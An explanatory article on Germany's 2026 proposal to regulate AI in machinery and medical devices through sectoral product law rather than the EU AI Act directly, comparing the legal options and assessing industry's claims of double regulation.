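# Germany's 2026 proposal to move AI in machinery and medical devices from the AI Act to sectoral law

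## How does EU law regulate AI built into products?

In spring 2026 the German government pressed the EU to regulate artificial intelligence inside products such as machines and medical devices through the safety law for each kind of product, known as sectoral law. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, would no longer apply directly to that AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, made this change for machinery. AI in medical devices remains under the AI Act, but a separate proposal to move it to sectoral law is pending.

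Understanding what such a move would change requires some knowledge of product safety law, the AI Act, and the annex that links them.

### Product safety law

The EU regulates many manufactured goods through laws that follow a common template, the New Legislative Framework of 2008. These laws set essential requirements, which are general goals, such as that moving parts must not injure the operator or that a medical device must do more good than harm. The manufacturer chooses how to meet them, including how thick a guard should be or which sensor a robot needs. Before selling the product, the manufacturer must show that it meets the requirements through a procedure called conformity assessment.

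The manufacturer works out which laws cover its product, analyses the risks, designs the product to reduce them, and collects the evidence in a technical file. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, by which it takes legal responsibility, and puts the CE marking on the product. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement that the product meets every EU law that requires the marking, not a seal of official approval. Public authorities mostly get involved later, through market surveillance, in which they check products already on sale and can order unsafe ones off the market.

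General goals don't specify how much a manufacturer has to do, so the European standards organisations write harmonised standards, technical documents that turn those goals into measurements, tests and design rules. Once the Commission, the EU's executive, has cited a standard in the Official Journal, a product that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer that doesn't follow one has to prove with its own evidence that its solution meets the requirements.

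For AI, most of these standards do not exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, describes the delay. In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to produce standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Much of the dispute over AI in products stems from this delay, because without standards manufacturers have to interpret the new legal requirements themselves.

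For many products, the manufacturer carries out the conformity assessment alone, which is called self-assessment. For riskier products, the law requires the involvement of a notified body, an independent organisation, such as the German testing company TÜV SÜD, that a member state has designated for the task and notified to the Commission. The notified body examines the design, the manufacturer's quality system or both, and issues a certificate if it is satisfied. If it took part in the production checks, its identification number usually appears next to the CE marking.

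Two product laws matter most for the German proposal:

- The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, covers machines in a broad sense: assemblies with a drive system and at least one moving part, built for a specific use. Industrial robots, saws, cranes and lawnmowers all fall under it, and so do safety components sold separately. By its own text it applies from 20 January 2027. Until then the older Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, governs the same goods through national laws.
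- The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), Regulation (EU) 2017/745, has applied since 26 May 2021. It covers instruments, implants, software and other articles that a manufacturer intends for diagnosing, monitoring or treating people. A program that looks for tumours in a scan can be a medical device in its own right, with no hardware around it. A sister law, the IVDR, Regulation (EU) 2017/746, has applied since May 2022 to tests on samples from the body, such as blood.

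Neither is mainly about AI. They ask whether the machine or the device is safe, whatever makes it work.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI as a technology and sorts it by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, describes four levels. The highest covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. The last of these bans, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. The second level is high-risk systems, which a company may sell only if it meets strict requirements. Limited-risk systems are subject to transparency rules. For instance, a chatbot's maker must make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine. All other systems are minimal risk, and the Act mostly leaves them unregulated.

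The AI Act classifies two categories of AI systems as high-risk. The first covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. The second covers AI in products regulated by the laws listed in Annex I. Roughly, this AI is high-risk if it relates to safety and the product law requires a third-party check. The Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. The German proposal concerns the second category.

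Most duties under the AI Act fall on the provider, which is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. Under Article 25, a manufacturer that sells a machine or device with high-risk AI inside, under its own brand, can become the provider of that AI even if another firm wrote the software. Readers can follow the duties article by article in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

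| Article | Duty in plain words |
|---|---|
| 9 | Find the system's foreseeable risks and reduce them, throughout its life |
| 10 | Use relevant and representative data, and examine them for bias |
| 11 | Write the technical file before sale and keep it up to date |
| 12 | Build in automatic logging of events |
| 13 | Give users clear instructions, including the system's limits |
| 14 | Make it possible for people to oversee, overrule and stop the system |
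| 15 | Reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| 16 | Meet all of the above, pass the conformity assessment, sign the declaration, affix the CE marking |
| 17 | Run a quality management system with written procedures |
| 18 | Keep the documents for ten years |
| 19 | Keep the logs, as a rule for at least six months |
| 20 | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules |
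| 21 | Give authorities evidence and logs when they ask with reasons |
| 22 | If based outside the EU, appoint a representative inside it |
| 23 and 24 | Importers and distributors: check markings and papers before passing the system on |
| 25 | Sort out who counts as the provider, and get suppliers to share what the provider needs |
| 49 | Register the system in an EU database (Annex III uses only) |
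| 72 | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale |
| 73 | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days at the latest |

Articles 9 to 15 cover the system itself, and the rest cover the conduct of the companies that make and sell it. The regulation of July 2026 kept all the listed duties but changed details in several of these articles, for example by letting somewhat larger firms use simplified paperwork.

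Much of this would look familiar to a machine builder, who already analyses risks and keeps a technical file, but the Act differs in what the analysis must cover. *Article 9*, which the European Commission publishes on the official help site for the Act, requires the provider to look for risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights". Fundamental rights include equal treatment and privacy. The provider must consider foreseeable misuse as well as correct use. It must test the system against measures and probability thresholds set in advance, and continue until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

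Article 10 extends this to data. A diagnostic program trained on scans from one group of patients may work badly for others, even if the code has no faults. The article therefore requires data with suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. Providers must also check the data for gaps and for biases that could affect safety or lead to unlawful discrimination.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge of an AI system be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly, and disregard its output. The article also mentions a stop button. The system's design must help these people stay aware of automation bias, the habit of trusting an answer because a machine gave it.

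Two requirements in the table apply more narrowly to products. A machine or device whose AI is high-risk only through Annex I does not go into the database under Article 49. For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of incidents that breach fundamental rights, since the MDR and IVDR have their own systems for reporting injuries and malfunctions.

These duties do not yet apply to anyone who makes AI for products. Before July 2026, the Act set their start date as 2 August 2027, but it is now 2 August 2028. The German government was therefore arguing about the duties' expected burden and benefit before any manufacturer had to comply with them.

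### Section A and Section B

Annex I has two parts, and they work quite differently. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*, a web edition of the list, keeps the old numbering and marks the change of 2026. Before July 2026, Section A held twelve laws. They covered:

- machinery
- toys
- recreational craft
- lifts
- equipment for explosive atmospheres
- radio equipment
- pressure equipment
- cableways
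- personal protective equipment
- gas appliances
- medical devices
- in vitro diagnostic devices

Section B listed eight transport laws, covering civil aviation security, two- and three-wheeled vehicles, farm and forestry vehicles, marine equipment, railways, the approval of cars and lorries, the general safety of motor vehicles, and civil aviation as far as it concerns drones.

The split reflects how each law regulates products. The Section A laws and the AI Act both use the New Legislative Framework, which relies on essential requirements, standards, notified bodies and CE marking, so they fit together with few changes. Vehicles and aircraft mostly follow an older model, in which a public authority must approve a design under detailed technical rules for that sector before the manufacturer may sell the product. Lawmakers did not want to add a second system on top of that model.

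The automatic logging of events required by Article 12 illustrates the difference. Because the MDR is in Section A, the requirement binds the manufacturer of a surgical robot with high-risk AI from the date the AI Act's product rules apply, without further legislation. The manufacturer builds in the logging, following a harmonised standard if one exists. Article 43 makes the AI requirements part of the assessment that the MDR already prescribes, so whoever checks the robot under the MDR also checks the logging. One technical file, one declaration of conformity and one CE marking cover both laws. Article 8 also lets the manufacturer include the AI testing and paperwork in its existing MDR procedures.

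Drones fall under Section B, so Article 12 does not apply to their manufacturers. Before July 2026, Article 2(2) of the AI Act exempted high-risk AI in Section B products from nearly all of the Act. Only the rule on classification, a clause on reviewing the Act, and Articles 102 to 109 applied, though a provision on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI under an authority's supervision, could apply later. Articles 102 to 109 each amend one of the eight Section B laws, requiring the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components under that law.

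So the logging rule applies to the drone only through a further legal act. The Commission has to draft this act under the aviation law, with a version of the rule that suits drones. If it is a delegated act, Parliament or the Council can block it. Once the act applies, the manufacturer must build in the logs, and the bodies that certify drones check them along with the other requirements. Until then, the manufacturer has to follow existing aviation law but has no logging duty under the AI Act.

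How much protection carries over into sectoral law depends on the wording at each stage. Taking a requirement into account is weaker than applying it, and leaves the Commission room to adapt. The eight articles refer only to the requirements for the system itself, in Articles 8 to 15, so they create no comparable path for quality management, monitoring after sale or incident reports. They also set no deadline. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the 2026 regulation, the sectoral acts will incorporate the requirements only "in due course" (Official Journal of the European Union).

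Aviation also shows how easily this approach can leave gaps. The 2024 Act inserted an instruction for the Commission to consider the AI requirements into parts of the aviation regulation, but lawmakers later found that it did not cover all the relevant powers. The 2026 regulation added the instruction to seven more articles. The recitals call this a technical correction and mention no harm from the gap. Under Section A, the gap could not have arisen in this form, because the requirements apply without any such instruction.

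Section B products are still substantially regulated. A car, for example, needs an authority's approval before it goes on sale, while most machines do not. But Section B has no rules aimed at AI until someone writes them, so moving a law there from Section A replaces requirements that apply without further legislation with requirements that the Commission has yet to draft. For machinery, the 2026 regulation obliges the Commission to draft these requirements by a fixed date and to reflect a longer list of AI Act duties than the older Section B laws contain.

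### The Digital Omnibus and the trilogue

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, created the opportunity for such a move. An omnibus is a single law that amends several others. The Commission proposed this one mainly because the standards, national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment were late, and companies would soon have had to meet their duties without them.

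The original proposal does not seem to have included moving AI in machinery to sectoral law. Its full title, as given in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), lists two laws to amend, the AI Act and the aviation regulation. The title of the final law also lists the Machinery Regulation, which was added during the negotiations.

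Those negotiations begin with a proposal from the Commission. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, each work out a position on it. Parliament adopted its amendments to the omnibus on 26 March 2026. Negotiators from Parliament and the Council then meet behind closed doors with the Commission, in what is called the trilogue, to agree on one text. That text has no legal force until Parliament and the Council have each formally approved it. A government that wants something in the final text can press for it in the Council, with the Commission, or in public.

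The AI Act took more than three years from the Commission's draft in April 2021 to signature in June 2024. The omnibus took less than eight months because it had a deadline of 2 August 2026, when the duties for high-risk systems under Annex III would otherwise have begun to apply. Parliament settled its position on 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

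## What did Germany ask for?

Germany's demands grew over about six months. In October 2025 the government wanted more time and matching definitions. By early 2026 it also wanted a lex specialis clause, under which the more specific law applies instead of the general one where both cover the same matter. In April 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised to push for an exemption for industrial AI, but did not specify which change to the law would create it. By then, industry groups and the European Parliament were working with their own, more far-reaching drafts.

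### The position paper of October 2025

The government sent its position paper to Brussels on 23 October 2025, about four weeks before the Commission proposed the omnibus. heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* describes a long list of requests that the ministries in Berlin had negotiated for weeks. The main request on AI was to postpone the high-risk rules by one year for both the sensitive uses in Annex III and the products in Annex I. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger had first suggested this several months earlier. The government also wanted to delete the fundamental rights impact assessment, which public bodies and some companies must carry out before using certain high-risk systems.

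The government asked for only modest changes on products in the paper. It wanted EU laws to define the same terms in the same way, which the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, for example, do not. Table.Media's *Digital omnibus* (2025) sums up the German aims as more clarity, less overlap and harmonised legislation. Neither account mentions moving a product law from Section A to Section B.

That idea had already appeared in the *Position Paper on the Call for Evidence on the Digital Omnibus*, a document in the German parliament's lobby register. It contains a request to write the high-risk requirements for all Section A products into sectoral law, on the model of Section B. The paper dates from the consultation the Commission held before making its proposal.

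Wildberger's public remarks that autumn were no more specific than the paper. At a summit in Berlin on 18 November, the day before the Commission presented the omnibus, he hoped for "a big bold step in the right direction", according to Euronews' *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (2025). That month, the industry ministers of 18 countries, including Germany, signed the Friends of Industry's *Berlin Declaration* (2025). They wanted authorities to apply the AI Act in a way that favours innovation, and they wanted guidelines to help manufacturers work out whether their systems are high-risk. They did not propose changing which products the Act covers.

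### The lex specialis clause

After the omnibus reached the Council, Germany sent written comments on 16 January 2026 and more in late February. The February comments appear in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a working document (WK 3257/2026) with remarks from 21 governments. The German officials called their views preliminary and referred to the October paper and the January comments. They complained that the draft still lacked their lex specialis clause and stressed its importance "again", so they had probably proposed it in January.

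The clause would have become paragraph 2a of Article 8. For each AI Act duty, a manufacturer whose product falls under a Section A law would check whether the sectoral law has a specific provision with the same objective. If it does, complying with that provision would also count as meeting the AI Act duty. Otherwise, the AI Act duty would still apply. The conformity assessment would follow the procedure in the sectoral law.

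The clause covered the requirements for the system itself in Articles 8 to 15, the duties of providers and other companies in Articles 16 to 27, and the rules on monitoring after sale, incident reports and market surveillance in Articles 72 to 84.

Germany argued that the AI Act's rules are often general, while some sectors, such as medical devices, have or will soon have more specific ones. It gave the example of a company that has the unnecessary burden of running two slightly different quality management systems for one product. Under the clause, a maker of diagnostic software could have relied on the quality system it already runs under the MDR. But if the MDR has no provision aimed at bias in training data, Article 10 of the AI Act would still have applied to that software.

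Germany drafted two other provisions to accompany the clause. The first, a new paragraph in Article 9, would have exempted providers from taking risk management measures for fundamental rights that the system's intended purpose obviously does not directly affect, or that the Section A law already addresses. The second, for machinery only, covered manufacturers that follow Annex IX of the Machinery Regulation, a procedure in which a notified body approves the manufacturer's full quality system. They would have counted as meeting most of Article 17, but would still have had to meet its requirements on risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting.

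Spain backed the lex specialis clause on the condition that a sectoral rule could replace an AI Act rule only if it was at least as detailed. The German wording lacked this requirement, so a single sentence in a sectoral law could replace a long article of the AI Act if both had the same objective.

Germany did not ask to move product laws in its comments on Articles 2, 6, 8 and 43, where such a request would most naturally belong. The only wording it proposed for Article 2 concerned research. Other governments were already discussing a move. In the same Council of the EU document, Finland mentioned a proposal by Orgalim, an industry association, to move all of Section A into Section B, and supported the Commission's separate plan to do this for medical devices. Germany said only that, after questions from industry, the government was "currently examining the implications for industrial companies".

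Germany opposed the Commission's plan to relax the registration rules. Under that plan, providers working in a sensitive area listed in Annex III would no longer have to register a system they had concluded was not high-risk. Germany objected that authorities would then have no clear picture of what was in use. It also preferred a fixed delay of 12 months to the Commission's flexible one, and the regulation of July 2026 set a fixed 12-month delay for AI in products.

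### The February declaration

Also in February 2026, the industry ministers of Germany and 12 other countries issued a political appeal, the Friends of Industry's *Joint statement on strengthening the competitiveness of European industry* (2026). The other countries were Austria, Croatia, the Czech Republic, France, Italy, Luxembourg, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain. Most of it concerns energy prices, emissions trading and red tape in general. On AI, the ministers wanted the omnibus to clarify how the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation interact. They also wanted deadlines that leave companies enough time to work with the delayed guidelines and standards.

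The ministers did not ask to move machinery out of Section A, and they did not mention medical devices. Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules* reports that ten countries backed the appeal, but the statement lists 13. The error makes it easy to confuse these countries with the ten that objected in April to moving products out of the AI Act's direct scope. Six countries belong to both groups. The two positions are compatible because a government can want a clearer boundary between the AI Act and sectoral law without wanting to take machinery out of the AI Act.

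### Merz's speech in Hanover

At the Hannover Messe industrial fair on 19 April 2026, Merz argued that AI for industrial use needs more regulatory freedom in the EU than AI for consumers. He promised to ease the burden and, "where possible, to exempt industrial AI from the current regulatory straightjacket" (Rinke and Burger, 2026, *Germany’s Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation*).

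"Industrial AI" is not a category in the AI Act. It could mean the AI in a robot that a company sells, or software that a factory uses to screen job applicants. The screening software is high-risk under Annex III, and no change to Annex I would affect it. Medical devices fit the term poorly. The closest match in Germany's February comments was a proposal to give providers of generative AI meant exclusively for industrial applications until August 2027 to start marking its output as AI-generated.

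Merz did not name a legal form either, so it is unclear which one Berlin backed in April. The word "exempt" suggests more than the February clause, under which the AI Act remains the default wherever sectoral law has no matching rule. It could refer to a transfer of machinery alone or to the Annex I merger, the plan to move all Section A laws into Section B, which Parliament had adopted three and a half weeks earlier. It is also possible that Berlin meant a broader priority rule like the one machine builders had drafted. Germany's earlier papers don't settle the question, because in February the government was still examining industry's proposals.

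### The legal forms compared

Each form would have changed the AI Act as it stood before July 2026. The version of the priority rule in the second row comes from VDMA, the German machine builders' association.

| Form | Products covered | AI Act rules that stop applying | What replaces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's lex specialis clause | All products under the 12 Section A laws | Articles 8 to 27 and 72 to 84, but only where sectoral law has a specific rule with the same objective | That sectoral rule |
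| VDMA's wording for Article 8(3) | All products under the 12 Section A laws | The whole Act, to the extent that more specific sectoral law covers the risks behind Articles 9 to 15 | The sectoral law that covers those risks |
| Annex I merger | All products under the 12 Section A laws | Nearly everything, including Articles 8 to 27, 43, 72 and 73. The rule on classification in Article 6(1) stays | AI requirements that the Commission has yet to write into each sectoral law |
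| Transfer of machinery alone | Machines and safety components under the Machinery Regulation | The same rules as in the merger | AI requirements that the Commission has yet to write under the Machinery Regulation |

Parliament voted for the merger on 26 March 2026. Digital Watch had earlier reported pressure from three political groups. The centre-right European People's Party wanted a lighter regime for all industrial sectors, and the liberal group Renew wanted broad exemptions for industrial AI and for AI that businesses sell to each other. The European Conservatives and Reformers wanted cuts for systems unrelated to safety. Together, the three groups came close to a majority.

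DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* (2026), a defence of the merger by a trade association for digital industry, explains that under Parliament's version, lawmakers would delete Section A and list its laws in Section B. The Commission would then write the AI requirements into those laws through delegated acts, which is faster than passing 12 new laws. Parliament also specified that the Commission must not go beyond the AI Act's requirements. This would prevent stricter AI rules for products such as machines or toys, but would not by itself prevent weaker ones.

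Critics object that Section B was not made for laws that follow the New Legislative Framework. DIGITALEUROPE replies that Section B already contains one, the directive on marine equipment. But in the same answer it also counts marine equipment among the regimes that do not follow this framework, which weakens the precedent. Its better argument is that vehicles and aircraft have been in Section B from the start, and that nobody considers their AI unregulated.

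VDMA wanted, at a minimum, to move the Machinery Regulation into Section B. It called a merger of both sections the "most elegant" solution, but would have accepted a transfer that left the other 11 laws where they were. Medical devices, toys and lifts would then have stayed under the AI Act's direct rules. In plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*, the association's deputy executive director, Hartmut Rauen, called the omnibus the last chance to spare machinery from double regulation. The medical technology association BVMed instead wanted Article 8 to establish the MDR as lex specialis, much as the German government did.

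VDMA also proposed a fallback in case machinery had to stay in Section A. It would add a rule to Article 8(3) of the AI Act, modelled on Article 9 of the Machinery Regulation, which settles overlaps between that regulation and more specific product laws. Under this rule, where a more specific Section A law wholly or partly covers the risks that Articles 9 to 15 address, the AI Act "shall not apply" to the system "to the extent that that specific legislation covers such risks".

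The VDMA wording resembles the German clause but would have gone much further. If AI controls a robot arm that works next to people, the main danger is that the arm hits someone, which machinery law already covers. Under the VDMA wording, the AI Act would therefore no longer apply to that risk, and the manufacturer could argue that it needs neither the logging under Article 12 nor the human oversight under Article 14 to control it. Under the German clause, the manufacturer would first have to find a specific provision in machinery law with the same objective as Article 12, and another for Article 14. That is much harder than showing that machinery law covers the risk. Risks that machinery law does not address, such as discrimination, would have remained under the AI Act in both versions.

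During the final negotiations, the Council Presidency, the member state that chairs the Council's work, proposed letting the Commission use implementing acts to limit the AI Act's application wherever a sectoral law had similar AI requirements. VDMA objected that the Council would have very little power to stop such acts. If lawmakers could not agree on a substantial simplification, VDMA preferred to keep the original provisions rather than accept a halfway solution that might create even more confusion.

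### Would this be an exemption?

Merz used the word "exempt", but the main defenders of the move to sectoral law reject that word. DIGITALEUROPE insists that no product would leave the AI Act's scope and that AI in machines and medical devices would still count as high-risk. In its view, only the procedure would change, with the requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight applying to manufacturers through sectoral law.

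Opponents call the same plan a "sector exit". According to DIGITALEUROPE, the testing organisation TÜV AI.Lab found that 11 of the 12 Section A laws contain no requirements specific to AI, and concluded that moving them would in practice exempt them. The TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies, predicted a gap of five to ten years. The German Trade Union Confederation warned the labour minister in March that people who work alongside machines would lose protection. In April, 32 organisations, including the European consumer organisation BEUC, signed an open letter against the merger. The certifiers have a commercial interest in mandatory checks, which bring them work, while the companies behind the merger have an interest in fewer checks.

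The two sides are largely describing different points in time. DIGITALEUROPE correctly replies that the TÜV figure describes sectoral law today, before anyone has added AI requirements. But that law would also apply between the transfer and the Commission's new acts. During that period, the AI in a machine would still count as high-risk under Article 6(1), but that classification would carry no duties.

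The move would leave a gap in manufacturers' duties only if the Commission's acts applied later than August 2028, the start date that the omnibus was about to set for the product duties. DIGITALEUROPE relies on this when it calls any additional delay negligible. Opponents have some reason for doubt, because the older Section B laws are loosely worded and set no deadline.

Germany's February clause would have avoided this gap, because it would have replaced an AI Act duty only with a sectoral rule that already existed. But companies would have had to compare two laws article by article, and a disagreement about whether two provisions share an objective could have ended up in court.

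## Why does industry call the rules double regulation?

A program that looks for tumours in scans is a medical device, so its maker has to comply with the MDR. If the program counts as a high-risk AI system, the maker also has to comply with the AI Act. Both laws require a risk analysis, a quality system, a technical file and monitoring after sale, but the wording and details differ. Manufacturers call this double regulation because they have to meet two sets of requirements for one product, and they doubt that the second set makes it safer.

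DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), an open letter of 12 March 2026, describes companies as "caught in a double or even triple layer of regulation" and asks lawmakers to move the product laws from Section A to Section B. DIGITALEUROPE counts 48 trade associations as signatories, including the Federation of German Industries (BDI), the digital association Bitkom, the machine tool association CECIMO and MedTech Europe.

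The argument was already nine months old, having appeared in DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package* (2025) in June 2025, in Bitkom's *AI Act Simplification* and in a July position paper by the BDI (2025). The three texts share several paragraphs almost word for word. The 48 signatures on the letter therefore show that industry agrees on the demand, but they are not 48 separate findings.

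For Section A products, Article 43(3) of the AI Act makes the AI requirements part of the sectoral conformity assessment, as it did before July 2026. DIGITALEUROPE overstated the complaint in its Q&A of April 2026 when it claimed that manufacturers of robots and of medical devices with AI have to put each product through two assessments, which "cannot be merged into one". It explains the rule correctly later in the same document. Its more careful claim is that the single procedure still makes manufacturers do the same work twice.

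### Where the duties overlap

How far the rules duplicate each other depends on the duty and on whether the product is a medical device or a machine. For machines, the comparison below describes the rules before July 2026, while machinery law was still in Section A. For medical devices, the AI Act duties remain law and start to apply in August 2028.

| Duty | Already in the MDR | Already in the Machinery Regulation | What the AI Act adds |
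|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A continuous process throughout the device's life | Risk assessment and risk reduction during design | Risks to fundamental rights, and tests against thresholds set in advance |
| Quality management | A full system for nearly every manufacturer | Only for manufacturers that choose the Annex IX procedure | Written procedures for handling data |
| Technical file | Yes | Yes | Origin and preparation of training data, design choices, measures for human oversight |
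| Monitoring after sale | A plan, data collection and regular reports | Sample tests and complaint records where the risk warrants them | Checks that the AI still meets its requirements, including when it interacts with other AI |
| Logging | No general duty | Records of safety decisions by software, kept for a year | Automatic logs of events throughout the system's life |
| Cybersecurity | IT security for software | Protection of safety functions against tampering | Defences against attacks on training data and models |

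The MDR and the AI Act have very similar requirements for risk management. Both require a continuous process that covers foreseeable misuse and uses data from devices already in use. Suppose a program for spotting skin cancer misses more tumours on dark skin. The MDR requires its maker to address this because missed tumours endanger patients. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the same for that reason and also because the program treats patients unequally. One set of tests could serve both laws, but for the AI Act the maker would also have to look deliberately for unequal results and document what they mean for patients' rights.

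The AI Act's quality management rules overlap more with existing requirements for medical devices than with those for machinery. A medical device maker already has written procedures for design, risk, suppliers, complaints and contact with authorities, and Article 17 of the AI Act lists most of these again. It mainly adds data management, meaning how the company collects, labels, stores and filters its training data. The Machinery Regulation contains no general requirement to run a quality management system. Many machine builders have one anyway because their customers expect it, but for a company without one, Article 17 would have been a new burden, which may be a good reason to object to it but isn't double regulation.

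Article 11(2) of the AI Act requires a single technical file for both laws, but that file does get longer. In interviews for Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, the German forklift maker Jungheinrich complained of having to produce 20 or 50 documents and then keep them up to date. "I honestly don't yet know how to handle this monster", its representative said. The AI Act already let small and medium-sized enterprises use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The regulation of July 2026 extended this to somewhat larger firms, but Jungheinrich is far too large to benefit.

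For medical devices, the overlap is also large in monitoring after sale. Article 72(4) of the AI Act lets manufacturers add the AI elements to the monitoring plan they already have under the MDR. The Act originally required the Commission to prescribe a template for the AI plan, which could have forced companies to rewrite a working plan in a second format. Bitkom and DIGITALEUROPE both asked lawmakers to drop the compulsory template, and lawmakers did so. The regulation of July 2026 provides only for guidance with a voluntary template, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027 (Official Journal of the European Union).

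The associations hardly mention logging, although the overlap there supports their case. The Machinery Regulation requires software-based safety systems to record data on their safety decisions, and manufacturers must ensure that this data remains available for a year. The AI Act also requires logging and generally sets a minimum retention period of six months. A manufacturer could meet both requirements by keeping one log for a year, but it would have to check that the log contains everything each law requires.

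The letter's "triple layer" probably refers, at least for machines, to the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements. Lawmakers had dealt with this overlap before the omnibus. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that meets the act's essential security requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the system's declaration of conformity covers them. The regulation of July 2026 repeats this rule in Article 42 of the AI Act to make it easier to find. Medical devices fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, so their makers need to show under the AI Act itself that they have protected the system against, for example, data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data.

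### Terms that do not match

Two laws can require the same work without much harm if their terms have the same meaning, but DIGITALEUROPE argues that they often don't. Its main example is changes a manufacturer makes to a product after sale. The AI Act uses the term "substantial modification", while the MDR, according to DIGITALEUROPE, uses "significant change" and sometimes "substantial change".

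DIGITALEUROPE describes a substantial modification as a change that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee. Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines the term more narrowly, because the change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which it was assessed. An unplanned bug fix that does neither is not a substantial modification.

The MDR's rules on changes to devices are more complicated than DIGITALEUROPE suggests. "Significant change" is a term from Article 120, which concerns older devices that stay on sale under certificates from before the MDR. "Substantial changes" appears in the rules on quality systems. For a new device whose design a notified body has approved, the important rule is in Annex IX, which requires the manufacturer to get the notified body's approval for any change that could affect the device's safety, performance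 or conditions for use.

These tests can have different results for the same update. A company might retrain its tumour program on new scans once a year, as it said it would in the first assessment. After one such update, the program finds more tumours but also raises more false alarms. Under the AI Act, this need not be a substantial modification, because the company had planned it. Under the MDR, it could well need the notified body's approval, because the program's performance has changed. DIGITALEUROPE is right that a manufacturer has to analyse the update twice. But the manufacturer doesn't face contradictory requirements, since it can comply with both laws by following the stricter one.

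Machinery law has a similar problem, which is more confusing because both laws use the term "substantial modification". Under the Machinery Regulation, a modification is substantial only if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk and, as a result, the machine needs new guards, protective devices or certain other protective measures. A software update that makes a robot worse at recognising people might affect its accuracy under the AI Act without requiring any of these measures. The two laws also define "safety component" differently, which affects what counts as high-risk.

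DIGITALEUROPE's other main example is risk, where it sees two "fundamentally different regulatory philosophies". The AI Act requires a manufacturer to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, whereas the MDR allows it to accept a risk that the medical benefit justifies. DIGITALEUROPE concludes that no company can do both at once.

The texts of the AI Act and the MDR are closer than this. Both define risk, in almost identical words, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires manufacturers to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design, but it allows a remaining risk if the manufacturer can judge it acceptable, so companies do not have to remove all risk. The MDR also requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, but specifies that this means "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk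 ratio".

The AI Act has no counterpart to the MDR's requirement to weigh risks against benefits, and this part of the complaint is justified. A program that detects tumours usually flags scans that score above a threshold. If the maker lowers the threshold, the program misses fewer tumours, but more healthy people undergo needless biopsies. Under the MDR, the maker must weigh these outcomes against each other. The words "technically feasible" in the AI Act shouldn't be read as requiring the lowest threshold, because a needless biopsy is also a harm and the overall risk must be acceptable. Someone who read only those words might miss this. Article 9 also doesn't specify what the maker should measure acceptability against. For a medical device, the obvious answer is the benefit to patients, and guidelines could settle this without moving the MDR.

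Hacker and colleagues also object to the word "accuracy" in Article 15. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a program that declares everyone healthy is 99% accurate and medically useless. They prefer the MDR's approach, which relies on clinical evidence and the balance of benefit and risk, and suggest replacing "accuracy" with "performance metrics". The wording is clumsy, but Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which leaves room to choose the metric. A manufacturer can report how many sick patients the program finds and how many healthy ones it clears, as it would for the MDR.

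Companies also said that the two laws seem to order clinical testing and CE marking differently. The MDR requires clinical evidence before the marking, while the AI Act seemed to suggest that the marking should come first. This was a more serious problem because, before July 2026, the AI Act's Article 60 on real-world testing covered only the sensitive uses in Annex III. The regulation of July 2026 extended it to Section A products, including medical devices, and allows such tests at any time before sale, which should remove most of the difficulty.

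### How the AI Act limits duplication

The AI Act contains several rules meant to limit overlap with sectoral law. Article 8(2) lets manufacturers fit AI testing and paperwork into their existing sectoral procedures. Article 9(10) lets them combine AI risk management with an existing risk process, and Article 17(3) does the same for quality management. According to DIGITALEUROPE, the Commission's AI Office argued that such provisions, particularly Article 8, already make the two sets of rules work together.

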